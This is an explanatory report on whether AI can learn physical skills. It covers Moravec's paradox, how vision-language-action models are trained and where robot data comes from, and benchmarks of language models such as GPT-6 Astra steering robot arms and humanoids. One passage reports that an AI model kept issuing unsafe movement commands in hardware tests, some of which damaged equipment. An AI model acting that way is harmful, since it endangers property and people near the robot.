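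LeCun instead wants robots to have a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change after an action, using abstract features and ignoring unpredictable detail. He thinks people have something similar, since a ten-year-old who has never cleared a dinner table can do it on the first try. He also argues that words can describe only the upper levels of a plan. A trip from New York to Paris can be broken down into catching a plane, taking a taxi to the airport and walking to the lift, but no language describes the muscle movements of the walk.

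If LeCun is right, the operator route fails for language models, because they will never become the general AI that it starts from. NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) summarises an interview in which he warned that the industry's emphasis on such models could stall progress towards intelligent systems. That would not refute Binder's claim about what a general AI could do. LeCun expects robots to handle unfamiliar tasks after training on about a century's worth of ordinary video and a little data from the robot itself, which is close to what the fast-learner route predicts. He said this while promoting a rival method, months before general-purpose language models began to control robots well.

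### Hurst's objection

Jonathan Hurst has less to gain from pessimism because he co-founded Agility Robotics, which sells a humanoid robot called Digit. Quanta Magazine asked him in early 2026 whether Digit could manage any staircase or doorway, and he replied, "Not reliably." That October, MIT Technology Review asked researchers whether more training data would produce general-purpose robots, and Hurst called the premise fundamentally flawed, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

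Two remarks that Hurst made at a panel in December, reported by Shao, help explain this view. He said that simulations cannot capture every physical interaction between a robot and the things it handles. Robots learned to walk in simulation, but the method is more limited for handling objects, because feet on a floor are much easier to simulate than fingers in a bag of laundry. He also said that a robot's joints may need new commands a thousand times a second, whereas language software can run on distant computers. He expects it to be 20 to 30 years before robots can do household chores.

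The second remark suggests that a language model could decide what to do while a faster controller on the robot works out how to move. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, says that a robot told "I'm thirsty" can now work out that it should find a drink and pick it up, steps that somebody would once have had to program. DeepMind's robots do this with vision-language-action models, neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction and output movements.

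Skill at computer work seems to carry over unevenly to physical work. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) lists planning, understanding the assignment, vision and hand control among the skills a robot must master. Office work also requires planning and understanding context, and language models have improved at both. But it involves nothing like controlling the force of a grip, so an AI operating a robot may depend on a human or an AI having first built a good controller for it to direct.

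### A law or a record of past methods

Moravec attributed his observation to computers' lack of processing power and did not present it as a law. The retina detects edges and motion in about a million parts of an image, ten times a second. A computer needs a few hundred instructions for each of these ten million detections, so the retina does the work of at least a billion instructions a second. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) multiplied this by 100,000, the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, and estimated that the whole brain does the work of 100 trillion instructions a second. The personal computers of 1999 fell short by a factor of a million. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, an essay reposted by Writings by Ray Kurzweil, he expected two or three more decades of progress to close the gap.

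They did, roughly on schedule. Erdil puts the brain at between 100 trillion and 10,000 trillion operations a second, comparable to a single H100, a chip widely used in data centres. Yet in early 2026 robots with access to such chips still couldn't be relied on to climb just any staircase, so a lack of computing power cannot fully explain their limitations. Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998) gave an early sign of this when it conceded that *Mind Children* got one short-term prediction badly wrong, since useful household robots had not appeared.

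The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further and denies that the paradox has any predictive value. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in January 2026, he argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Playing noughts and crosses is easy for both people and machines, and predicting share prices is hard for both, but researchers find such tasks dull or hopeless and seldom discuss them. That leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ, and this selection produces a negative correlation between how hard a task is for people and how hard it is for machines.

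Narayanan's best historical example is computer vision, once a standard illustration of Moravec's paradox. Around 2012, computers became much better at recognising objects because researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips. Most of the underlying ideas predated Moravec's book. Narayanan concludes that it is "false comfort" to assume that robotics must improve slowly.

The selection effect undermines Moravec's paradox as a rule about all tasks. It doesn't account for the narrower gap between programming and handling objects, because researchers have worked hard on both and made much faster progress on programming. The paradox is better understood as a record of which skills AI could learn with the methods of each period, along with a plausible reason for the order. It suggests that AI will acquire physical skills later than office skills, but gives no reason to think it will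 never acquire them. Progress in computer vision shows that a lag of decades can end within a few years.

### Three obstacles under one name

A skill can be hard for machines because it is harder to program, because less data exists for it, or because it needs better hardware, and each problem calls for a different remedy. If a robot crushes an egg, for example, it may have done so because no programmer could write a rule for how hard to grip, because its training included too few eggs, or because its fingers cannot feel the shell.

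When Moravec wrote, the main obstacle was the difficulty of programming robots, and machine learning has since removed much of that difficulty. Roboticists have known for more than 40 years how to keep a robot's marker at the right pressure on a whiteboard, by programming the arm to act as if it had a soft spring pointing into the board and a stiff one along its surface. But this method requires detailed knowledge of the robot, the surroundings and the task, so it never extended to handling objects in general. A trained network doesn't need that knowledge spelled out for each new task.

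A newer obstacle is the shortage of data. Language models could learn from existing books and web pages, but no comparable store of robot movements exists. Ken Goldberg of UC Berkeley calls the difference a "100,000-year data gap", according to The Robot Report. The fast-learner route is aimed at this obstacle. Some roboticists think the form of the learning matters more than the amount of data. Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics textbook, told Quanta Magazine that vision-language-action models are the wrong design and that networks should be built to learn force and acceleration from the start. Tedrake favours large-scale data collection.

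Roboticists disagree most about hardware. Tedrake says that blaming it is making excuses, whereas Lee doubts that the humanoids now on sale can handle objects nearly as well as people. Teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot, can help settle the question for each task. If a robot fails to pick up an egg on its own but succeeds when a person steers it, its body is good enough for that task and the fault lies in the controller or its training. However, the person may succeed only by moving the robot very slowly, which lets it get by with little control of force but takes longer.

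Poor sensors can also limit the data that robots collect. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that the money now going into training humanoids will not make them dexterous. According to Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, his reasoning is that robots lack sensors to record the signals behind human touch. For some skills, better sensors may therefore have to come before more data can help.

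## How robots learn physical skills, and the shortage of data

Robots that handle varied objects have usually learned by copying people, but there are few recordings for them to copy. In September 2026 a humanoid that had learned largely from videos of people at work completed just over half of its chores in homes it had never entered. Optimists expect that with more data, robots will be able to do the rest. Sceptics doubt that anyone can collect enough data soon, or that copying is the right way to learn.

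### From camera images to movement

A typical vision-language-action model is π0.5, which Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, built at the start-up Physical Intelligence. It controls a robot with two arms and a wheeled base. When someone tells the robot to put away the dishes, a cycle begins:

1. The network receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction. It converts them all into tokens, so that it can process a patch of an image in much the same way as a word.
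2. It writes the next small step in words, such as "pick up the plate".
3. From the images and this step, a smaller part of the network produces a chunk, which is a short run of target positions for the arms, grippers and body. It starts with random numbers and refines them ten times, until they describe a plausible movement.
4. Simple motor controllers move the joints towards these targets, at a rate of 50 targets a second. The network then takes in new images and produces the next chunk.

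Each target consists of 18 or 19 numbers, one for each degree of freedom. No other software plans the path or checks for collisions, so the network has to learn not to knock over a glass.

Black and colleagues built the network from a model already trained on pictures and text from the web, so it could recognise a plate before it had controlled a robot.

Large networks are slow, so *Helix*, which the humanoid maker Figure announced in February 2025, uses one network to interpret the scene and a faster one to output movements 200 times a second. Only the faster network has to keep up with the joints, which partly answers Jonathan Hurst's objection about speed.

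### Copying demonstrations

Most of the training is imitation learning. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes the usual method, in which a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and a network learns from the recordings. Black and colleagues give the objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

max over *θ* of E[ log *p*(*A* | *o*, *ℓ*; *θ*) ].

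Here *o* is what the robot sensed at one moment in a recording, *ℓ* is the instruction, and *A* is the chunk of movements the person made next. *θ* is the network's adjustable settings, *p* is the probability the network gives to that chunk, and E is the average over all the recorded moments. Training raises the probability the network gives to the movements the person made, but the formula doesn't measure whether the plate reached the sink.

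Robots have learned more by copying demonstrations than some experts expected. The man who designed the test for humanoids told Scientific American that he had thought inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, after enough demonstrations. Cameras apparently capture enough of the visible effects of force for some tasks, so the claim that video lacks the information needed to control force is too broad.

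The main weakness of imitation is that small errors accumulate. A skilled operator rarely lets a plate slip, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover when one does. After a mistake, the robot faces a scene unlike those in its training. Its next movement is more likely to be wrong, which takes it even further from them.

Suppose a task takes *T* decisions, and the network errs with probability *ε* at each one while the scene looks familiar. If it always recovers, it makes about *εT* errors. If it never recovers, every decision after the first error is also wrong. When an attempt goes wrong, the first error comes about halfway through on average, so the expected number of errors is roughly *εT*²/2. With 100 decisions and an error rate of one in a thousand, a network that never recovers makes about five errors per attempt, compared with 0.1 for one that always does.

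Chunks help by reducing the number of decisions the network makes. A minute of movement at 50 targets a second has 3,000 targets, but if each chunk lasts a second, the network decides only 60 times. But the robot may then act on a view of the scene that is up to a second old. Engineers can also deliberately record recoveries from mistakes, for example by having a person take over whenever the robot starts to go wrong.

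### Practice, simulation and prediction

In reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, the robot learns from its own mistakes, and its reward can depend on whether it finished the job. It can also become faster than the person who taught it. But practice takes many attempts, and on a real robot each one lasts as long as the task itself. Someone has to reset the room between attempts, and bad attempts can break things.

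Developers therefore often use reinforcement learning to refine a single skill, which produces highly capable specialist models. However, Machine Herald's *Physical Intelligence Unveils π0.7, a Steerable Robot Foundation Model* (2026) reports that Physical Intelligence's newer general model, π0.7, matched such specialists in April 2026 at laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes.

Simulation lets robots accumulate practice quickly. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller for whole-body movement that trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 environments running in parallel. Even if each ran no faster than real time, one hour would yield about 23 years of practice. The engineers varied the simulated conditions at random so that the controller would not rely on one set of conditions, and it then worked directly on real robots.

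Handling objects is much harder to simulate. Friction depends on surface roughness too fine to measure, and soft objects bend where fingers press them. Ken Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he says this is why robots trained in simulation often fail with physical objects.

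A world model could avoid some of this difficulty, because it learns how scenes change from video instead of relying on hand-written physics. A robot could use one to compare the likely results of several movements before choosing. *NORA-1.5* (2025) instead uses a world model during training, to help score possible movements. *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling* (2026) cites several world-action models, which combine prediction and control. Yann LeCun warns that if a world model gets the physics wrong, a robot that practised in it would learn movements that fail. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that some video models are beginning to learn how the physical world works, but describes their move into physical settings as being at an early stage.

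### New homes, new tasks and new bodies

Generalisation can mean success in a new room, with a new object, at a new task or on a new robot. A controller may manage one of these without the others, so the design of a test matters as much as the score. Rivière and Denain also warn in *Where Autonomy Works* (2026) that a task can look solved in a demonstration when robots still perform it unreliably in use.

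Black and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version got the same number of different examples, so only the variety of places changed. They then tested the robots on putting dishes in a sink, packing a drawer, putting away laundry and making a bed, in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on recordings from the test rooms.

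For these four chores, data from about a hundred homes was enough to remove most of the disadvantage of working in an unfamiliar one. This doesn't show that the robot did the chores well, since it could be equally mediocre in familiar and unfamiliar homes. The scores also included partial credit, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. Further trials in three real homes, with ten attempts at each task, gave similar results.

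Only about 400 hours of the training data came from mobile robots in homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as robot arms fixed to tables and the web. When Black and colleagues left out the data from other robots, the robot did significantly worse at the chores. Leaving out the web data had no significant effect on the chores, but it made the robot worse at picking up kinds of objects it had never handled.

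In 2026, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model went further and took on new tasks. The company had a robot use an air fryer without collecting any demonstrations of cooking with one. *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, in The Decoder, reports that the robot failed to load a sweet potato by itself but succeeded when a person talked it through each step. Machine Herald reports that this coaching raised the success rate from 5% to 95%. *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain*, in BusinessGhana, adds that the team found only two related episodes in the training data. In one, a different robot pushed an air fryer shut, and in the other, a third robot put a plastic bottle inside one.

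The robot must have combined skills learned elsewhere, which earlier controllers had rarely managed. But the coach supplied the plan, so the test is stronger evidence that the robot can carry out unfamiliar instructions than that it can work out what to do. Developers can use the recorded coaching to train the part of the model that chooses the steps, after which the model can do the task without a coach. The model also folded laundry on a robot although it had no training examples of that robot doing the task. The Decoder reports that it performed about as well as experienced operators on their first try with the same robot.

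Independent checks of such results are rare, and companies usually run few trials. In 2025 the Toyota Research Institute published a more careful comparison, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. The researchers trained a controller on about 1,700 hours of robot data from many tasks, then adapted it to each test task. They compared it with controllers trained only on that task, running the trials in random order and not telling the evaluators which controller was in use. The pretrained controllers succeeded more often and coped better with changed conditions. They also needed three to five times less data to learn a new task, which is a real reduction but far smaller than the hundredfold one assumed in the fast-learner argument.

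### Figure's thirty homes

The largest published test in unfamiliar homes is Figure's, from 17 September 2026. Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in its humanoid robot with a new model, Helix 2.5. According to *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 极客公园, the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or make a bed. It failed if it only partly completed the task, ran out of time, or needed a person to step in for safety.

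*A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that a robot made the bed in 94 of 140 attempts (67%), finished the towels in 87 (62%) and collected all the toys in 56 (40%), or 56% overall. The robot's model was pretrained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. An otherwise identical model without this pretraining had a success rate of only 8%, which is good evidence that data from people can help a robot.

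The robot had not encountered the homes, toys, towels or bedding before, but Figure had trained a separate version of the model for each chore, using demonstrations recorded elsewhere. The Chinese outlet 腾讯科技 reports in *Figure租了30套房* that none of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of Index. But Index was growing by about 50,000 hours a day, and 1.9% of one day's growth is nearly 1,000 hours.

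Pretraining raised success in unfamiliar homes almost sevenfold, so Nikolai Ensslen, a rival developer of humanoids, goes too far in taking the results as proof that imitation learning does not generalise. Tony Zhao, who heads the rival company Sunday Robotics, made a stronger objection when he said that Figure's robot still fails almost half the time. Sunday's own robot had folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%, although each of its trials involved one garment and each of Figure's involved four towels. If each item had the same independent chance of success, Figure's 62% would correspond to about 89% per towel, and Sunday's rate would correspond to about 96% for four garments. The number of items per trial therefore explains only part of the gap, but Sunday's results, unlike Figure's, do not come from 30 unfamiliar homes.

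Google DeepMind has concentrated more on dexterity. Carolina Parada announced its newest vision-language-action model on 10 November 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), reports laboratory results for more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Success rates were 30% to 100% above the previous baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots finished 20% to 30% faster. The gains in success rate appear to be relative, so they don't show how often the robots succeed. A rise from 20% to 40% would count as a gain of 100%, as would a rise from 50% to 100%. In a factory trial with Mercedes-Benz, a second model kept track of the job while the new model moved the robot's arms and hands.

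### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years comes from converting text into reading time. The roboticist Mahi Shafiullah presented the conversion in a talk and credited it to Kevin Black, the first author of the π0.5 paper. It assumes that a person reads 238 words a minute and that a word is 1.33 tokens. For Llama 3, a language model that Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the steps are:

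- 15 trillion tokens ÷ 1.33 ≈ 11.3 trillion words
- 11.3 trillion words ÷ 238 ≈ 47 billion minutes
- 47 billion minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 790 million hours
- 790 million hours ÷ 8,760 ≈ 90,000 years

Rounded up, that is 100,000 years of reading day and night. By contrast, Goldberg put the largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 at about one year. Shafiullah gives similar figures of 10,000 hours for Physical Intelligence's private data and 4,000 hours for a large public collection. Goldberg remarks that at the current rate of collection, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

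More robots could collect the data faster, however. Recording around the clock for 100,000 years would produce 876 million hours of data. A robot that records for 20 hours a day produces 7,300 hours a year, so 10,000 robots would need 12 years to record that much and 100,000 robots would need just over one year.

Unless these robots could already work by themselves, people would have to steer them. Keeping 10,000 robots busy would take about 35,000 operators working 40-hour weeks. At an assumed wage of $24 an hour, paying the operators for the whole dataset would cost about $21 billion, not including robots and repairs. For comparison, Fox reports that Figure alone has made an initial commitment of $3.5 billion to computing infrastructure. Closing the data gap this way would be expensive, but it would not take millennia.

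### Where the data could come from

Developers can choose among four main sources, and the cheapest hours tend to be the least directly useful.

| Source | Main cost | Usefulness for training |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A robot and an operator for every hour | Exact record of the robot's own movements, but slow to gather in many places |
| Simulation | Computing, and the work of building the simulator | Very good for walking, unreliable for handling objects |
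| Video of people | Payments to the people filmed, and filtering | Wide variety of places and tasks, but no robot commands and no record of force |
| Working robots | Low if the robot earns its keep | Exact and realistic, but limited to jobs that robots can already do |

Video of people has grown fastest. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app through which people record themselves cooking, cleaning or working. Within four months Figure had paid them $15 million and was receiving 30 minutes of video every second. If uploads had always run at that rate, Figure would have paid about $3 per hour of video. Uploads presumably started more slowly, so the true cost is probably higher, though still well below the cost of a robot with an operator.

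By October 2026 the rate had reached 35 minutes of video a second, according to Fox. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of video would take about 48 years. Figure says it is on a path to a hundredfold increase, which would cut that to six months. Figure discards poor recordings and near-duplicates, so the usable amount is smaller. Every 1,000 hours in the collection cover 373 tasks and 116 places.

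The harder problem is that a video shows a hand moving but not the commands that would make a robot's hand do the same. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds 35,000 years of video, but he does not expect anyone to be able to recover precise finger movements from flat images in the foreseeable future. Some skills need less precision. In September 2025, Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced that robots could find their way through cluttered rooms after training only on video filmed from a person's viewpoint. For finer work, the results of Helix 2.5 suggest using human video for broad experience and a smaller number of robot demonstrations for precision.

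### Whether more data brings predictable progress

Developers of language models could justify enormous spending because of scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's error falls as data, model size or computing power grows. A common form is

*L*(*D*) = *L*₀ + *k* / *D*^*α*,

where *D* is the amount of data, *L* is the prediction error, *L*₀ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and *k* and *α* are constants fitted to experiments. A company that knows them can estimate what ten times more data will bring before it pays for the data.

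Figure looked for a similar pattern by training four models on one, two, four and eight shares of Index, with everything else unchanged. Each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement. From the first three results, the company forecast the fourth with an error of 0.54% of the total range. In 2025, another robotics company, Generalist, published curves for data, model size and computing power with its model GEN-0. The Toyota researchers also found that performance rose predictably with the scale and variety of pretraining.

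These curves are encouraging, but Figure's measures how closely the model predicts movements, not how many chores it completes. Figure reported chore success rates only with and without Index, so the curve doesn't show how much data would raise the rate from 56% to 99%. Because mistakes accumulate, a small improvement in prediction could greatly increase the number of completed chores. It could also do little if the remaining failures come from rare situations that even a much larger collection hardly covers. An eightfold range is also small compared with the growth the company is planning.

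Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, is more optimistic. He told BusinessGhana that once a model starts to recombine what it has learned, its abilities grow "more than linearly with the amount of data". The air-fryer test gives this some support, but a test with one appliance is weak evidence for a general rule.

A lack of computing power does not seem to have held robots back. Epoch AI found that the largest models for handling objects were trained with only about 1% of the computing power used for frontier models in other fields. Developers could therefore have trained much larger models on existing chips if they had had enough data to make it worthwhile. Figure's plans will test this interpretation. Its agreement with the computing company Nscale gives it access to up to 100,000 Nvidia chips, starting in the second half of 2027.

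### Whether reading time is a fair measure

An hour of text is hard to compare with an hour of movement, and the size of the data gap depends heavily on the unit. At Black's reading speed, an hour of text contains about 19,000 tokens. An hour of π0.5's movements, at 50 targets a second and 18 numbers per target, contains 3.2 million numbers, excluding camera images. If each number counted as a token, matching Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would take about 530 years of robot movement instead of 90,000. But this count overstates the robot's data, because each target is nearly the same as the one before and adds much less information than a new word does.

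A robot may also need less experience than a language model. A 16-year-old can clear a kitchen after about 90,000 waking hours, which is a little over ten years of continuous experience. This shows that physical skill doesn't always take 100,000 years of experience to learn, although today's networks may need more than a person does because people learn more efficiently. Robots can also learn from data other than movement. For example, π0.5 drew on web data to deal with objects it had never handled.

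Robot data is also less varied than text, which makes the gap look worse than the difference in hours. Text covers almost every subject, but a thousand hours of towel-folding data mostly covers towels. π0.5 improved with more locations even when the number of examples stayed the same, so an hour in each of a thousand kitchens is probably far more useful than a thousand hours in one.

Shafiullah describes a method in which a person records 24 demonstrations in five minutes, then spends 15 minutes adapting an existing model before putting the robot to work. He considers this interpolation, meaning that the robot fills in between situations it has already seen. If so, the data must cover the full range of situations the robot will meet, and rare ones are hard to record.

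### Engineering in place of data

Goldberg proposes relying less on data by using what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, in which a robot's software consists of separate modules. One module might find a parcel in a camera image, another might calculate which joint angles bring the gripper to it, and a third might plan a path that avoids collisions. The first can be a learned network, while the other two can use geometry. Engineers can test and repair each module separately, which they can't do with a single network like π0.5 that converts images directly into movement.

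The aim is to get robots into paid work early so that they record data on the job. Waymo's driverless taxis and the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, both work this way, with people helping when something goes wrong. In four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 robot-years of data, which the company then used to improve the sorting and to teach the machines to stack parcels.

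At that average rate, 100,000 years of data would take 18,000 years to collect. If the amount recorded doubled every year, it would take about 14 years. The data would also have to cover new kinds of work, because sorting parcels teaches a robot something about stacking them but little about laundry. The π0.5 experiments suggest that data from other robots and tasks transfers to some extent, and Goldberg's plan depends on this transfer.

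The Robot Report contrasts Goldberg with Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who believe that learning from large amounts of data will let humanoids perform surgery or replace factory workers within a few years. They disagree mainly about timing, since Goldberg accepts that networks trained on data will eventually surpass hand-built modules and expects general-purpose robots to become common one day. Since he wrote in August 2025, Figure has gathered human video so quickly that his joke about waiting 100,000 years is out of date. Yet its robot failed 183 of 420 chores, which supports his advice to start with narrower jobs. Neither side was relying on general-purpose language models, which by the autumn of 2026 could control robots without training on robot data.

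## General-purpose language models as robot operators and programmers

In July 2026, general-purpose language models could barely operate a robot. Anthropic had been testing its Claude models on robots for almost a year. According to *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, the company used a robot dog in Project Fetch and a drone in Project Pilot to find out when Claude could operate such machines from start to finish. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models Anthropic tested that July completed at most 5.5% of a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

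On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, promoting it as able to do anything a person can do on a computer. Users soon found that it could also move a robot. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave the model a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The model had painted a good copy by its fifth attempt. This kind of transfer is expected on the operator route, where an AI steers the robot itself. By late November, the best models could pick up simple objects reliably and completed roughly half the tasks in broader tests, though slowly and at a high cost.

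### The control loop

Zhang and colleagues give the clearest account of how a language model steers a robot. Their robot has two arms, and each round of control goes as follows:

1. The model receives the instruction, images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, and the current position of both grippers.
2. It decides where a gripper should go next and sends a target of up to seven numbers for each arm. Three give the position, three the angle of the gripper, and one how far it should open. The model also writes a short note explaining the move.
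3. Ordinary software with no learned parts checks the target. If the arm can reach it, the software works out which joint angles would bring the gripper there, a calculation called inverse kinematics, and plans a path. Otherwise it returns an error and the robot stays still.
4. The arm moves, and the model receives new images along with the distance by which the gripper missed its target, such as 20 millimetres.
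5. The model compares the result with what it intended and chooses a correction or the next step.

The model has up to 100 rounds to finish. It gets no depth measurements, so it has to estimate distances from the pictures. Unlike π0.5, which produces 50 targets a second, Astra chooses one target, waits for the arm to stop, and looks again.

To test how well the model handles surprises, Zhang and colleagues tampered with this loop in eight pick-up scenes that Astra had already solved. When they turned the images upside down, it succeeded in all eight. When they shifted every movement by an average of 10 centimetres, it succeeded in three, and when they reversed the direction of the coordinates, it succeeded in four. In one of those four, the model wrote in its notes that it had mixed up forward and backward. The numbers are rough because there was only one attempt per scene, but a controller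 that only replayed memorised movements would probably have failed every scene in the last two tests.

Scores also depend on the interface between model and robot. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robots run by GPT-6, cites an earlier finding that this was true for Claude. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI company SenseTime and other institutions, found that Astra completed 15.6% of a set of simulated tasks when it specified positions for the gripper, 18.1% when it gave directions and distances, and only 9.7% when it had to set the joint angles itself. A low score may therefore partly reflect a poor interface.

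### Writing code or choosing each movement

A language model can control a robot by choosing every movement or by writing a program that then runs the robot by itself. Vasily Toropov of Toloka, a company that sells AI training data, compared the two methods on a two-armed robot in October. In the easier test, the robot had to put one object into one container. In the harder test, it had to pick the right object from three and put it into the right one of two containers. Each test had 20 scenes.

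In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested two ways of using Astra to control a robot. In the first, Astra wrote a program that found the objects in the image, built a 3D model of the scene and planned a path. The program succeeded in 60% of the easier scenes and 30% of the harder ones (6 of 20). In the second, Astra looked at the images and chose the movements itself, and it succeeded in 90% of the harder scenes (18 of 20). The program failed almost every time on objects with unusual shapes, such as clamps, because whoever writes it has to foresee every case. An operator doesn't need to foresee every case because it can look again after each move.

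Writing code still has advantages over choosing movements directly, which cost about $5 per attempt, because a finished program needs no further calls to the language model. Toropov says that one engineer can now build such a program with Astra in a couple of evenings, whereas it used to take several engineers several months. The program is the kind of modular software that Ken Goldberg recommends. The labour saved is early evidence for the engineer route, even if the program itself was mediocre.

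Code also suits movements that are too fast for a language model to choose one at a time. Zhang and colleagues had Astra write a controller for playing an 88-key piano with a pair of robot hands, and improve it through trials in simulation. The controller sent the hands 45 joint commands every twentieth of a second. When someone instead had Astra steer a four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second, the robot kept going for only five seconds, according to 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

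### High scores in simulation

The first large test of Astra as an operator used RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks with a public leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues gave it 50 attempts at each task. It succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, more than any of the 40 specialised controllers on the leaderboard, the best of which scored 19.3%. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.9% with the same connection. The language models had one advantage over the specialised controllers, because only they received a written description of each task and how it was scored.

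Astra's success rate varied widely between tasks. It succeeded in 60% of attempts at arranging blocks to form the largest possible number, where no specialised controller exceeded 5%. But it never inserted tubes into a rack and built a tower in only 2% of attempts, while the best specialised controllers succeeded 59% and 79% of the time, respectively. Since the simulated robot's body was capable of both tasks under specialised control, Astra's failures there must come from how it perceived the scene or steered the robot.

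The SenseTime-led team raised Astra's success on RoboDojo to 81.9% by changing two conditions. Before the test, Astra studied recorded demonstrations of each task and wrote notes and small helper programs for itself. During the test, it could use up to ten times the usual number of movement steps. The extra steps alone roughly tripled success, because Astra often noticed a failed grasp and tried again. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports success above 95% on several other tests under these two conditions, including one with a humanoid robot.

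Neither condition is easy to reproduce in a real kitchen. Usually, nobody has recorded demonstrations of a new task on that robot, and a robot that breaks a glass can't try again to pick it up. In tests without any demonstrations by a team at the chip company NVIDIA, Astra scored 66.3% on 120 simulated tasks when it controlled the robot directly. 虎嗅网 reports that the score rose to 74.8% when the model ran inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which gave it tools and a continuous record of the job.

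Results differ on how much Astra learns from a demonstration. In Zhang and colleagues' trials, one example from a different layout of the same task lowered success from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example consisted of images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it was text. They suspect the model may copy positions that no longer fit. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a combination of video frames, recorded movements and written steps raised success on five difficult tasks from 64% to 86%, although video frames alone did not help. The SenseTime-led team also found that the benefit shrank as the test became less like the recorded examples. Astra seems to use a demonstration as a worked example for a similar problem, which falls well short of the fast general learning that Ajeya Cotra expects.

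### Tests on real robots

Results on physical robots depend mainly on the task. The day after Astra's release, a group called RoboCurve reported 19 successes in 20 attempts at putting a block into a bowl, but only 2 in 20 at fitting a round puzzle piece into its slot, according to 虎嗅网.

The SenseTime-led team tried Astra on eight kinds of robot, from single arms to a humanoid, without demonstrations. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials, folded cloth with one arm in 2 of 4, and found objects with a wheeled robot in 9 of 23. It failed to insert a plug in all 11 trials, across three different robots. Zhou and colleagues measured an overall success rate of 40% on real robots in October, and some tasks that required precise angles failed every time. Zhang and colleagues stopped their hardware tests early because the model kept issuing unsafe movement commands, some of which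 damaged equipment.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a trial in which Astra had to put a flower into a vase, but the camera on the wrist holding the stem could not see the vase's mouth. A one-armed robot dropped the flower beside the vase. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm until its camera looked into the vase, and then inserted the flower. This shows what a general model can add, because a controller that copies people would seldom learn to move a camera for a better view. A person who steers a robot usually watches from where they stand and has no need to move its cameras.

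These results were out of date within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and XDOF, which supplies infrastructure to robot developers, evaluated it on its Ember-0 test, in which a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each and people label every mistake and collision. 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that average success rose from 19.6% for the September model to 41.2%. Success at picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%. The new model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

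XDOF benefits from excitement about robots and chose the tasks itself, but a rise of nearly 22 percentage points over 480 trials is far too large to be due to chance.

### A simulated humanoid that practises first

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tested language models on physical robot arms in its lab. Its *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026) moves to a whole body, a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

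For each of ten tasks, the model first gets five practice attempts in different scenes. Afterwards it can keep only the files it wrote, such as notes and code. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. It starts each one with a fresh copy of the files from practice, so it can't learn from one scored attempt to the next.

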